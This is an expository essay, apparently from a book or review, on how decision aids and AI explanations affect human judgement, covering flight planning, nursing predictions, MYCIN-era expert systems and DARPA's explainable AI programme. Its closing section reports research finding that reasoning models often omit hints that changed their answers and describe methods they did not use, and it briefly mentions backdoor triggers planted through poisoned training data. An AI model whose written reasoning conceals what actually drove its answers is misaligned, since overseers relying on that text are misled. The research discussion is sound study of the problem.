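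Sketching could also be slow and waste fuel on the San Antonio flight. Two pilots each made six attempts before they drew the route they chose. Another went all the way round the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. The pilot who chose the poor eastern route without any suggestion had picked whichever next point looked safer on each leg, and never compared the two directions as a whole. In the debriefing, he too said the western route was clearly preferable.

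Layton and colleagues therefore rejected the simple rule that designers should limit automation to keep people involved. They suggested having the computer find the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. The computer could also warn about a route that passes too close to a developing storm, or not suggest it. They did not test these ideas, and cautioned that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and overlook a better one. To provide a warning, designers would also have to foresee at least the type of mistake.

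*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan flights and change them from the ground. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith (1997) analysed the dispatchers' results together with those of the 30 pilots. He concluded that an early suggestion can affect both how people assess the situation and how they compare plans, and that a bad one can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

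Designers often know that a tool is incomplete. They may deliberately simplify its model of the task to save time or money, and rely on the user's expertise as a "safety valve". Smith showed that the tool can interfere with that expertise. The effect appeared in dispatchers as well as pilots, so it is less likely to be specific to one occupation, though both groups used the same tool. When the tool gives its answer may matter less in other work, since it made no significant overall difference in the diagnosis trial *From Tool to Teammate*.

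### Nurses and an early-warning tool

More than 30 years after the technician study, Woods worked on a much larger experiment with Dane Morey and Mike Rayo at Ohio State University. They published it in npj Digital Medicine in 2025 and discussed it that year in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10.

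Participants could always see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. In one condition they had no AI help. In others, the AI predicted, as a percentage, how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, marked data as relevant, or did both.

Participants did 53 to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Good performance meant high concern for patients who had an emergency and low concern for those who did not. The percentages are changes in how well participants distinguished the two groups, compared with their performance without AI, not changes in the number of mistakes.

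In a hypothetical example, participants without AI give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of 3 points. The best predictions would widen the gap to between 4.6 and 5 points, and the most misleading ones would reduce it to between 0.1 and −0.6. A loss of 100% means that participants are no more worried about the emergencies than about the other patients, and a larger loss means that they are more worried about the other patients.

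These participants had an advantage over the operator in Sorkin and Woods's model because they could examine every patient, whether or not the machine raised an alarm. The arrangement was also diverse in Woods's terms, since the algorithm struggled with some cases that participants without AI found easy. But participants did worse on those same cases when they saw a misleading prediction. Morey, Rayo and Woods think that the predictions changed how people assessed the patients, and that participants were neither lazy nor consciously leaving the decision to the machine.

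Marking the relevant data did not correct this. Marking alone had effects similar to those of the predictions, but weaker, and adding it to a prediction made no significant difference. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo attributes the lack of difference to the way the prediction was displayed, as a solid red bar that "swept everything else away". A less conspicuous display might give the marked data more influence, but none of the four conditions tested that.

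This is the strongest of these studies, mainly because of its size. Its results apply best to people in training, because most participants were undergraduates. The 12 licensed nurses are too few to show what experienced staff would do, although the analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience. Participants also rated records from past cases, whereas a nurse on a ward can go to the bedside, ask a colleague or look again in an hour, any of which might reveal the error. But she may also be busier than a participant in an experiment. According to *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, systematic reviews have linked overreliance on clinical decision aids to complex tasks, heavy mental load and the effort of verifying an answer.

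### Joint Activity Testing

The nurse experiment is an example of Joint Activity Testing, a method that Morey, Rayo, Woods and their colleagues have been developing since 2020. Testers choose cases ranging from ones the machine handles well to ones where it fails badly. People then work through the cases with and without the machine. The testers report how people's performance changes as the machine's performance gets worse, rather than a single average.

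The method addresses a weakness in current rules. The risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act both call for human oversight. In the AI Frontiers article, the researchers object that neither covers how the machine affects the overseer's judgement. A hospital could meet an oversight requirement by having a nurse review every prediction and still not know whether she would catch a wrong one.

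Joint Activity Testing costs more and takes longer than testing an algorithm alone, and it requires expertise in both the work and the analysis. Most of the Ohio State group's projects have had only 20 to 30 participants. Morey, Rayo and Woods are building software to make it easier to create cases and test early prototypes. They report that every technology they tested looked impressive in isolation, and that every test revealed serious vulnerabilities. This is less surprising given that they developed the method and chose hard cases to find vulnerabilities.

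The choice of cases also leads to the main objection. A tool that makes nurses much worse on its most misleading predictions could still be worth having if such predictions are rare. Based on the nurse results, if every prediction were either as good as the best or as bad as the worst, participants would do better on average with AI as long as bad predictions made up less than about 31 to 41% of cases. Few buyers would accept a tool that was wrong that often. Most real predictions fall between the extremes, so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows that "120% worse" is compatible with a large overall benefit.

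Morey, Rayo and Woods reply that an average can hide rare but severe failures. A hundred slightly better ratings for stable patients don't compensate for one missed emergency. This is a good reason to give severe errors more weight, but the hospital still needs to know how often they happen. A tool that prevents ten missed emergencies for every one it causes saves lives, even if any nurse could easily have spotted the one it causes.

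Reporting results separately for right and wrong machine answers lets a buyer weight them differently. In another made-up example, a machine answers 100 cases, 90 of them correctly, and a hospital can present its answers in two ways. With a cautious design, staff are right in 85 of the 90 cases where the machine is right and 5 of the 10 where it is wrong. With a persuasive design, they are right in 88 of the 90 and 2 of the 10. Both designs give 90 correct decisions, so an average would not distinguish them.

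| Machine is right in | Staff with the cautious design | Staff with the persuasive design |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 cases | 85.6 correct | 82.2 correct |
| 90 of 100 cases | 90 correct | 90 correct |
| 98 of 100 cases | 93.6 correct | 96.2 correct |

The cautious design is better if the machine is less reliable on the hospital's own patients than in the developer's tests. As the machine improves, the persuasive design becomes the better one, although at 98% accuracy the machine alone would do better than staff using either design. The table counts all mistakes as equally harmful and does not account for changes in people's habits. A nurse who has seen a tool be right 98 times out of 100, for example, may check it less carefully than one who has caught several of its mistakes.

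It is also hard to find out how rare the bad cases are. If a tool makes no serious error in 300 test cases, the true error rate could still be about 1%, and a large hospital might then see several serious errors a week. The rate can also change when the hospital admits different patients or replaces its monitors. Ward records would help, but they may miss the errors that nobody caught. If the tool rates a patient as low risk and nobody questions it, staff may record the later emergency as a sudden deterioration that no one could have predicted.

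## Why a trace of rules did not explain an expert system

One way to catch a machine's mistake is to check the reasons for its output. MYCIN, the antibiotics program that matched specialists in a blinded test, was among the first programs that could provide them. When it prompted a physician for information, the physician could type WHY to see the reason for the question. The physician could also type HOW to see where a fact had come from. MYCIN responded with a rule trace, a list in English of the rules it had applied or was trying to apply.

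### WHY and HOW

MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could name one, then tried to establish the facts those rules required, either from other rules or by asking the physician. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the program kept a "history tree" of its goals, with the rules it had tried for each and whether they had succeeded. The WHY command moved up the tree towards the main goal, and the HOW command moved down it towards the evidence.

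In a sample session, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and displays Rule 37. The program has already established three of the rule's conditions: the organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", scored 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

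The physician types WHY again and learns that Rule 3 will use the category to help identify the organism itself. She then asks HOW the program determined the fact about oxygen, and it cites Rule 27. When she asks how it determined that the organism is gram-negative, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question she answered.

MYCIN's programmers built every rule from a library of about 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so the program could translate a new rule without anyone writing an explanation for it. Because MYCIN generated its explanations from its rules, the two always matched. Explanations stored as separate text can become outdated if programmers change the program and forget to change the text.

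Clancey (2019) recalls that MYCIN's builders used its explanations every day to refine its medical knowledge. A trace was useful to them because they knew the reasons behind the rules or could ask the specialists. In *Explanation and dialogue*, a review of such programs, Gilbert (1989) concluded that traces helped people debug a knowledge base but were of limited value to most users.

### The rule about tetracycline

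When Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, he assumed that a tutoring program, GUIDON, could simply reuse the existing explanations. He was surprised by how little they helped students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) attributes the problem to the rules themselves.

One of Clancey's examples is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight years old. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, which people want to avoid. MYCIN contained the rule but none of these reasons. A physician who typed WHY could see only the rule and the goal it served. The rule had puzzled Clancey for years. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls that three months after he joined the project in 1975, he wrote an essay about why the rule was so difficult to understand.

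The program could correctly apply the rule against giving tetracycline to children without knowing that the drug can blacken their teeth. A physician needs to know this reason to judge when to break the rule. If a child may die of an infection that tetracycline would cure, black teeth are a small harm by comparison, but someone who knows only the rule can't tell whether it protects the child's appearance or life.

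Clancey's second example is an outbreak of meningitis around San Francisco caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus that people normally caught by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. Unusual winds had carried it to the city. The cases did not fit the usual rules, but a physician who understood how the infection spreads could still make sense of them.

When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. This suggests that the specialists had not left the reasons out through carelessness. Like the fire officer who credited a sixth sense, they could act well without being able to say why. Clancey thought that the intermediate steps usually stay the same from case to case, so an expert need not go through them each time.

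A justification also has no obvious stopping point. For example, asking how tetracycline settles in bone soon leads to a discussion of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already understand, such as an unwanted change to the body. The right stopping point therefore depends on the listener. Wallis and Shortliffe acknowledged that MYCIN did not adapt its explanations to the person asking or to what that person wanted to know.

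### What the rules mixed together

A trace could also mislead, because MYCIN's rules used the same form for medical knowledge and for conditions that controlled which questions the program asked. One rule connects alcoholism with certain kinds of bacterial meningitis, and also requires the patient to be over 17. The age condition is there to stop the program asking whether a small child is an alcoholic, but a reader might think it means that alcohol increases the risk only in adults.

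The scores are ambiguous too. They mostly look like measures of likelihood, but Clancey found that in rules about causes they generally also reflected how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A score of 0.4 might mean that an organism is fairly likely, or that it is less likely but dangerous to leave untreated. A physician who wants to disagree with the score needs to know which meaning was intended.

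The order of the questions was harder still to explain. In one session MYCIN asks about surgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in hospital, a throat infection, an ear infection, removal of the spleen and burns. At this level, the sequence had no plan for a student to find. The program tried the relevant rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so it asked about alcohol before steroids if the alcoholism rule had the lower number.

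MYCIN followed a sensible plan at a higher level than its individual rules. It established that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, and only then considered particular bacteria. But the specialists had built this plan into the order of the conditions within rules, and the program had no separate description of it to display.

### NEOMYCIN's strategy

Clancey and Reed Letsinger reorganised MYCIN's knowledge in a new program, NEOMYCIN, which stored diagnostic strategy separately from medical knowledge. MYCIN could already hold rules about the order in which to try other rules. One of them, for pelvic abscesses, put rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae ahead of rules mentioning another group of bacteria. This rule followed the principle of considering common causes first but didn't state it, and someone would have had to write another such rule for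 each disease.

NEOMYCIN contained the principle once, in general terms, along with a classification of diseases that marked which causes were common and which unusual. Suppose the program is considering bacterial meningitis and has dealt with the common causes. A general rule then makes it pursue any unusual ones. It looks these up, finds the gram-negative rods among them, and identifies a low white blood cell count as a relevant finding. Before asking about the count, it asks the broader question of whether anything has weakened the patient's defences against infection, as a physician might.

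The program could then explain why it asked a question by showing where the question fit in its plan. In *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, Hasling and Clancey distinguish concrete explanations of strategy, which refer to the current patient, from abstract ones, which state a general principle that a student could apply to the next patient.

Untangling what each part of a rule was for took many hours with the original specialists, and it did not by itself supply the medical reasons for the rules. Clancey describes a small program that supplied them by restating MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection. Its explanation of the alcoholism rule was that an alcoholic has weakened defences and may breathe bacteria into the lungs with secretions from the mouth and throat. Clancey did not want the program to work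 through such causes for every diagnosis, because physicians can't observe many of the steps and would diagnose more slowly if they tried to.

### XPLAIN's justifications

At MIT, William Swartout met the same problem in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at doses not much above the useful one. In spring 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, and he answered them himself. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, sorts the questions into three kinds.

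Some of the users' questions were about method, such as how the program had calculated a target, and the existing trace could answer these. Others asked for a justification. One user wanted to know why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, and Swartout explained that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The rest were about what the program's own questions meant. One user was unsure whether to call a patient's kidney function "stable" when it was abnormal but no worse than before.

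If a user asked why the program needed the patient's calcium level, it printed that it was beginning therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This showed where the program was in its procedure, but not why calcium mattered. Swartout compared such a program to someone who bakes a good cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

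Swartout's solution was a program, XPLAIN, that wrote the adviser and recorded its reasons as it did so (Swartout, 1983). XPLAIN started with two bodies of knowledge. One contained medical facts, such as that high calcium, low potassium and too much digitalis each make it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a lethal disturbance of the heartbeat. The other contained general methods, such as checking for any finding that can cause the same danger as too much of a drug, and reducing the dose if that finding is present.

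XPLAIN searched the facts for findings that fitted the method, found calcium and potassium, and wrote a check for each. When a user later asked why the adviser needed the potassium level, XPLAIN could go back to the method and facts that had produced the check. It explained that low potassium and digitalis contribute to the same danger, so the adviser would reduce the dose if potassium was low. If the user then asked about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer and pointed out the similarity.

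XPLAIN's justifications are an improvement because a physician can compare them with what she knows about the patient. But the sample answers explain why the dose should be reduced, not by how much, and XPLAIN did not address users' confusion over terms. The technicians who measured voltage at the wrong connector had similarly misunderstood the question, and a sound justification would not have corrected that.

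XPLAIN also drew its advice and its justification from the same facts. If those facts left out something important about a patient, the advice could be wrong even though the justification looked complete. By 1993, Clancey saw justifications in general as records of why somebody had written a rule, and no longer as objective proof that the rule was correct. Others could use these records to interpret and improve the rule.

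### Explaining before there is an answer

Cognitive systems engineers also objected to explanations that gave a full justification. Such a justification usually arrives after the program has reached its answer and gives only the reasons for it, so the physician has to judge the answer from one side of the argument. She might do better if the program showed her what it was considering while she could still contribute.

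The objection is only partly fair to MYCIN. Its users could type WHY before it reached a conclusion, and could ask afterwards why it had *not* reached a different one. MYCIN then listed what had stopped the relevant rules from applying. However, these commands only let users inspect the reasoning. A physician who saw from the trace that MYCIN was pursuing an unlikely organism could not tell it to try another.

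In *Grounding explanations in evolving, diagnostic situations* (1994), Leila Johannesen, Richard Cook and Woods studied how anaesthetists explain things to each other during brain surgery. They compared this cooperation with what happens when an AI system provides diagnoses and explanations. They were particularly interested in how colleagues keep each other informed about the patient and the progress of the diagnosis.

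The resident gave this kind of explanation during the aneurysm operation when he briefly remarked that a fast heartbeat was better than a slow one. He and his senior colleague were still looking for the cause of the original problem. Giving the full chain of reasoning would have taken longer and mostly repeated what his colleague already knew.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review whose authors include Clancey and Klein, connects explanation with common ground in the same way. It notes that a good explainer also has to decide what to leave out, because explaining something obvious can make the listener wonder whether she has misunderstood it.

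The comparison with anaesthetists has limits. Two colleagues at the same operating table share years of training and a view of the patient, but builders of consultation programs often hoped to help doctors who had no specialist nearby. Such doctors have much less shared background to rely on and may need the long explanation. They also have more time to read it during a meningitis consultation than anaesthetists have when a patient's heart rate suddenly drops.

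### The auditors who changed their minds

Evidence suggests that justifications do what the builders of expert systems wanted. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system offered three kinds of explanation: a trace of its reasoning, a justification, and an account of its strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their beliefs most.

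This supports Clancey and Swartout's view that a trace was not enough, and suggests that Scott and colleagues were right to expect explanations to help a program win acceptance. The sample was small, but its members were professionals judging work in their own field. Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006), in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, criticise earlier research for relying on simulated systems, as this experiment did, and report that users' expertise affects which explanations they choose.

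The dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* also found that justifications strongly improved people's opinion of a program. People even rated the program as easier to use, though the justifications had not made it easier. This is a reason for caution, because it suggests that a justification can improve people's general impression of a program beyond what it tells them. Having to press even one key could affect whether people looked at an explanation.

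An explanation can satisfy people without being true. Clancey mentions that medical students learned to think of bacteria "eating glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research had discredited this account, but it still worked as a memory aid. In a study that measured only whether students accepted the rule, the account would have counted as a good explanation.

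Greater agreement with the system is therefore a poor measure of an explanation if the system can be wrong. Suppose an auditor must decide whether each of 100 accounts contains a serious error, and the system's advice is right for 80 of them. The question has only two answers, so rejecting wrong advice gives the right decision.

| | Right advice accepted, out of 80 | Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | Total agreement | Correct decisions |
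|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 8 | 78 | 82 |
| Explanation that persuades | 78 | 16 | 94 | 82 |
| Explanation that exposes mistakes | 76 | 4 | 80 | 92 |

If we judge explanations by how much they increase agreement, the persuasive one is easily the best, although it doesn't improve the auditor's decisions at all. The other explanation barely changes agreement but prevents ten mistakes. Swartout hoped explanations would not only win trust but also help users discover when a program had gone beyond the limits of its expertise. A change in an auditor's beliefs can't by itself show whether an explanation helped in this way.

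Justifications may still be better than traces on this stricter test, because they give the user a claim about the world to check. If a physician learns that the tetracycline rule prevents black teeth, and then prescribes the drug to save a dying child, a good explanation has led the physician to disagree with the program. Mueller and colleagues accept persuasion as one goal of explanation, but only if it results from understanding how a system works and what mistakes it can make. They recommend testing how well the person and machine perform together.

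More agreement would be welcome if users were rejecting advice from a system that had been shown to be more accurate than they were, as Meehl thought clinicians did with formulas. Ye and Johnson expected their results to apply to other fields that, like auditing, involve decisions that have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In those fields it is especially hard to tell whether an explanation has persuaded people of something true.

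## Do the explanations of learned systems help their users?

MYCIN could at least print the rules it had applied. A neural network has no such rules to print. It learns from examples by adjusting a huge number of internal values, and seeing those values would not help a user. Explainable AI refers to methods meant to make the outputs of learned models understandable to people. DARPA, which ran a programme on it from 2017 to 2021, provided much of the early funding.

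### What DARPA wanted

Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, illustrate the program's aim with a picture of a cat. An ordinary network labels it a cat, with a probability of 0.93. DARPA wanted a system that would add that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and show the user an example of a feature. The user should then know when the system will succeed, when it will fail and how to correct it. DARPA had in mind people who depend on a machine's output, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a system's many recommendations to pursue.

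Eleven teams built explainable systems. A twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and its members included Hoffman, Klein, Clancey and the psychologist Shane Mueller. Gunning and Aha insisted on judging explanations by how much they help people, which requires experiments. Under the plan, teams would compare users who got full explanations, partial explanations or none.

Explainable systems typically display heat maps and lists of weighted features. A heat map colours an image to show which parts affected the answer. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes one way to make it. The program covers each patch of the image in turn, runs the network again and records how much the answer changes. Suppose a network gives a chest X-ray a 90% probability of showing a collapsed lung. Covering the top of the left lung lowers the probability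 to 40%, while covering the heart lowers it only to 88%. The program therefore colours the top of the lung red and the heart blue.

A list of weighted features serves a similar purpose for data in a table. A bank's network might give a card payment an 82% probability of fraud, compared with 5% for the average payment. One common method divides the difference among the payment's features. A foreign shop might add 40 percentage points, a large amount 30 and the time of night 15, while ten years as a customer subtracts 8.

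These displays leave a lot out. The doctor learns where in the X-ray the evidence was, but not what it was. The network may have detected the edge of the collapsed lung, or the tube that doctors insert to treat one, and the heat map could look much the same in either case. If the network relies on the tube, it will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. The bank's fraud investigator learns that the foreign shop strongly influenced the network's output, but not whether the network often mistakes holidaymakers for thieves.

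### Clues that users must interpret

Hoffman, Klein, Mueller and Clancey criticised the field while working in the programme. The group's 2023 article *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* calls many explanations "just clues or hints" about the model.

They objected partly to how developers worked. As Mueller and colleagues describe it, a developer would often assert that explanations should be simple, for example, then write an algorithm that produced simple ones and never test whether they helped anyone. Developers largely failed to use forty years of research, including Swartout's and Clancey's on expert systems. The 2023 article started from 165 reports on explainable AI, of which only 11 described experiments on how people performed with the system.

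They also thought the programme had started with the wrong picture of explaining, in which the system generates an explanation, the user receives and understands it, and performance improves. The group called this "spoon feeding". *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023) argues that people always have to explain the system to themselves. A user starts with a rough idea of how the system works, compares this with what it does, and revises the idea when the two don't match. Failures are especially informative. Someone who sees a network label a turtle as a rifle learns that the network doesn't recognise objects the way people do.

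People also don't always need explanations, though some early systems displayed them permanently. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lamia Alam that used a simulated diagnostic program. In that study, explanations affected people's trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the program was making errors or changing its diagnosis.

### The Explanation Scorecard

The group turned its view into a scale, the Explanation Scorecard, which ranks explanations by how well they help users work out a system's behaviour for themselves. The X-ray examples in this table are invented.

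| Level | What the user gets | For the X-ray network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What the system responded to | A heat map |
| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | Several collapsed lungs it detected |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | A collapsed lung it missed, and a fold of skin it mistook for one |
| 4. Reasoning | The rules or logic behind its decisions | "A thin line with no lung markings beyond it" |
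| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got those cases wrong | It misses untreated patients because it relies on the tube |
| 6. Exploration | A way to change the input and see what happens | The doctor erases the tube and runs the network again |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to correct the system while learning from it | The doctor marks the tube as irrelevant, and the network and its explanations change |

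Level 3 matters because a doctor who sees only successes can think of several theories that fit them all, and a failure rules some of these out. The article also warns that Levels 1 and 2 may lead users to trust the system more than they should.

Early in the programme, five of the eleven DARPA systems offered only Level 1 explanations. Three members of the group later scored 34 systems from the published literature. The individual scores show nine systems stopping at Level 1 and 14 reaching Level 6 or 7, though the article's conclusion gives 11 instead of 14. Developers were therefore giving users more ways to explore. But only one system diagnosed its own failures, and it scored 6 because a system's score is the highest level it reaches on the Scorecard.

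That scoring rule is a weakness because a confusing set of sliders can outrank a clear list of known failures. The first two raters also agreed on only about half the systems before they discussed their scores and refined the levels. More importantly, *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* leaves open whether explanations at higher levels give users a better understanding of the system. The Scorecard is useful for noticing what an explanation lacks, but a high score is not evidence that the explanation works.

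### What professionals asked for

In *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) report interviews with 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had developed or used AI, many of them in military or intelligence work. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. The researchers had expected everyone to want explanations, and better ones. Some did not care how a system worked, while others wanted to examine it in technical detail.

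Their wishes depended partly on their jobs. Legal specialists asked about biases and assumptions. People who bought systems wanted to know what data the developers had trained them on, and whether it resembled the data the systems would process in use. Trainers wanted a large collection of edge cases, meaning situations near the limits of what the system can handle, so they could teach users to recognise when they were approaching one. Evaluators wanted to be able to reach the developers when a system did something bizarre.

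Participants talked more about how a system worked in general than about why it had made a particular decision, the question most explainable AI addresses. Many preferred to work out how a system behaved for themselves. One participant would change a single input at a time and watch the output, or do a separate analysis and compare the answers. The same participant had understood one complicated topic better from a stranger's YouTube videos than from any other explanation.

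These interviews give developers good reasons to document failures and training data. But the group was small, and the researchers recruited it through their own contacts. As with the 1981 survey of doctors, what people ask for also may not improve their decisions.

### Better decisions or more agreement

Early experiments often found that explanations improved decisions, but mostly with an AI that was more accurate than the people using it, so anything that made people agree with it more would have raised their scores. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, instead used an AI about as accurate as the participants. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews and answering reading-comprehension questions. People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't add to the improvement. They made people more likely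 to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

People may not notice when an explanation makes their decisions worse. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching scientific papers to suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw highlighted text believed it was helpful, yet they made significantly worse decisions. The task and the participants were stand-ins for the real ones, so conference organisers might do better.

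More recent work has similar findings. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews studies of non-experts and reports that rules and examples often made people rely more on an AI's predictions, even incorrect ones. Explanations of individual predictions did not significantly improve performance compared with showing only the AI's confidence. To be worth including in the X-ray example, the heat map would have to be more useful than the 90% figure, which takes no extra work to display.

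Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, point out that most research has studied feature-based explanations. The evidence against weighted lists of features is therefore stronger than the evidence against other kinds of explanation, such as showing what would have changed the answer.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) discusses experiments in which researchers deliberately gave people wrong explanations. In one, participants classified birds with an AI's help, and wrong explanations made them less accurate, particularly if they were not experts. In another, participants identified architectural styles, and wrong explanations lowered their accuracy with the AI and left them worse at the task when they later did it alone.

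A loss of accuracy doesn't show whether people misunderstood the AI or only trusted it differently. Asking them to predict its output tests their understanding more directly. In one such study, participants learned from heat maps and then predicted the AI's answers for new images. How well they predicted had no clear link to how correct the maps were by technical measures. A developer could therefore improve a heat map by those measures without helping the doctor who reads it.

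### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that people accept wrong answers because checking them takes too much effort. In five online studies with 731 people, they varied the effort and the reward.

Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. The AI was right on 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% people scored in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the AI's chosen exit, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

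Highlighting the route made people accept wrong answers less often on mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but made no difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money and when the explanation was easier to use. A highlighted route, for instance, is easier to check than written directions such as "left, up, right", which the reader has to map onto the maze.

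This could be a sensible choice. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 cents and one suggestion in five is wrong. Checking then gains at most 2 cents on average, so it is worthwhile only if people value the effort at less than that. People can solve a small maze quickly without a highlighted route, but in a large one the route might cut the time needed from three minutes to 15 seconds, which can be enough to get people to check.

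But most explanations of learned systems are harder to check than a highlighted route. A person can follow the route to see whether it hits a wall or reaches the exit, while a heat map that marks part of an X-ray in red doesn't show whether the answer is right. Every wrong answer in the experiment also had a visible fault by design, whereas a real system can give a wrong answer with a plausible explanation. The result is good evidence that explanations help when they make an answer quick to check, but weak evidence that heat maps help.

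### Where explanations helped

Matt Turek, who managed the second half of DARPA's programme, reports in a 2021 presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that the programme's experiments involved about 12,700 people, 10,800 of them unsupervised, for instance online. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable for edge cases.

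This last conclusion seems to conflict with Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations make people accept wrong answers. Turek's slides give no effect sizes for the conclusion, so we can't compare the two directly. Both could be true, since an explanation might expose a mistake on one task and only sound convincing on another.

*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) supports the point about difficulty. The researchers first tried explanations on images of breast cancer cells, expecting the task to be hard for people without training in biology, but it was not hard enough. They then asked non-experts to tell apart five similar types of gull. Visual explanations raised accuracy from 56% to 72%.

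The accuracy of the explanations also matters. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), people answered queries about activities in videos. Seeing an AI's answers alone did not significantly improve their performance, but seeing answers with accurate explanations did. Inaccurate explanations were worse than none. A buyer who can't find out how often a system's explanations are accurate has little basis for expecting them to help.

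Some of the programme's successes helped people inspect a model rather than make decisions with its help. An attacker can tamper with a network's training data so that a hidden trigger, such as a coloured patch, later makes it give wrong outputs. Turek reports that a person using an interactive tool to look for possible triggers detected such networks better than the automated systems of September 2020 did alone. In another study, radiologists saw example X-rays chosen to teach them how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. They could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition. This shows that they had learned something about the algorithm, but not that they would diagnose patients better.

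Explanation methods can also be useful when no one reads the explanations. One team compared the evidence behind a network's answer with the evidence the network had learned from in training, and used the comparison to correct the answer. Accuracy on pictures of birds rose from 82.3% to 85.0%.

Turek also reports that letting users give a self-driving car advice as written rules improved its safety and increased their trust far more than explanations alone. Cognitive systems engineers would call this directability.

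### Models that write out their reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often read it or a summary of it. The text looks like what Clancey's students lacked, because it gives reasons in ordinary language and concerns the case at hand.

Explanations can also persuade people of wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which explanations made 308 people rely more on a model's answers, both correct and incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, since either gives the reader something to check.

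Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. If the hint changed a model's answer to A, it had evidently influenced the model, so faithful reasoning should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a reader can't treat length as a sign of faithfulness.

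*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), from Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal calculations estimated the sum, while another worked out that it ended in 5. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. This explanation came after the answer, but it shows that a model can describe a correct and familiar method that differs from the one it used.

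Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can serve as working memory. A model can adopt a professor's answer without writing anything down, but a long calculation is harder to do that way. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) repeated earlier tests, but with misbehaviour that required more complicated reasoning, and the models revealed it in their text. The low figures from the hint experiment therefore don't justify dismissing all written reasoning. Those figures also come from older models, and the several generations that have replaced them may have different rates.

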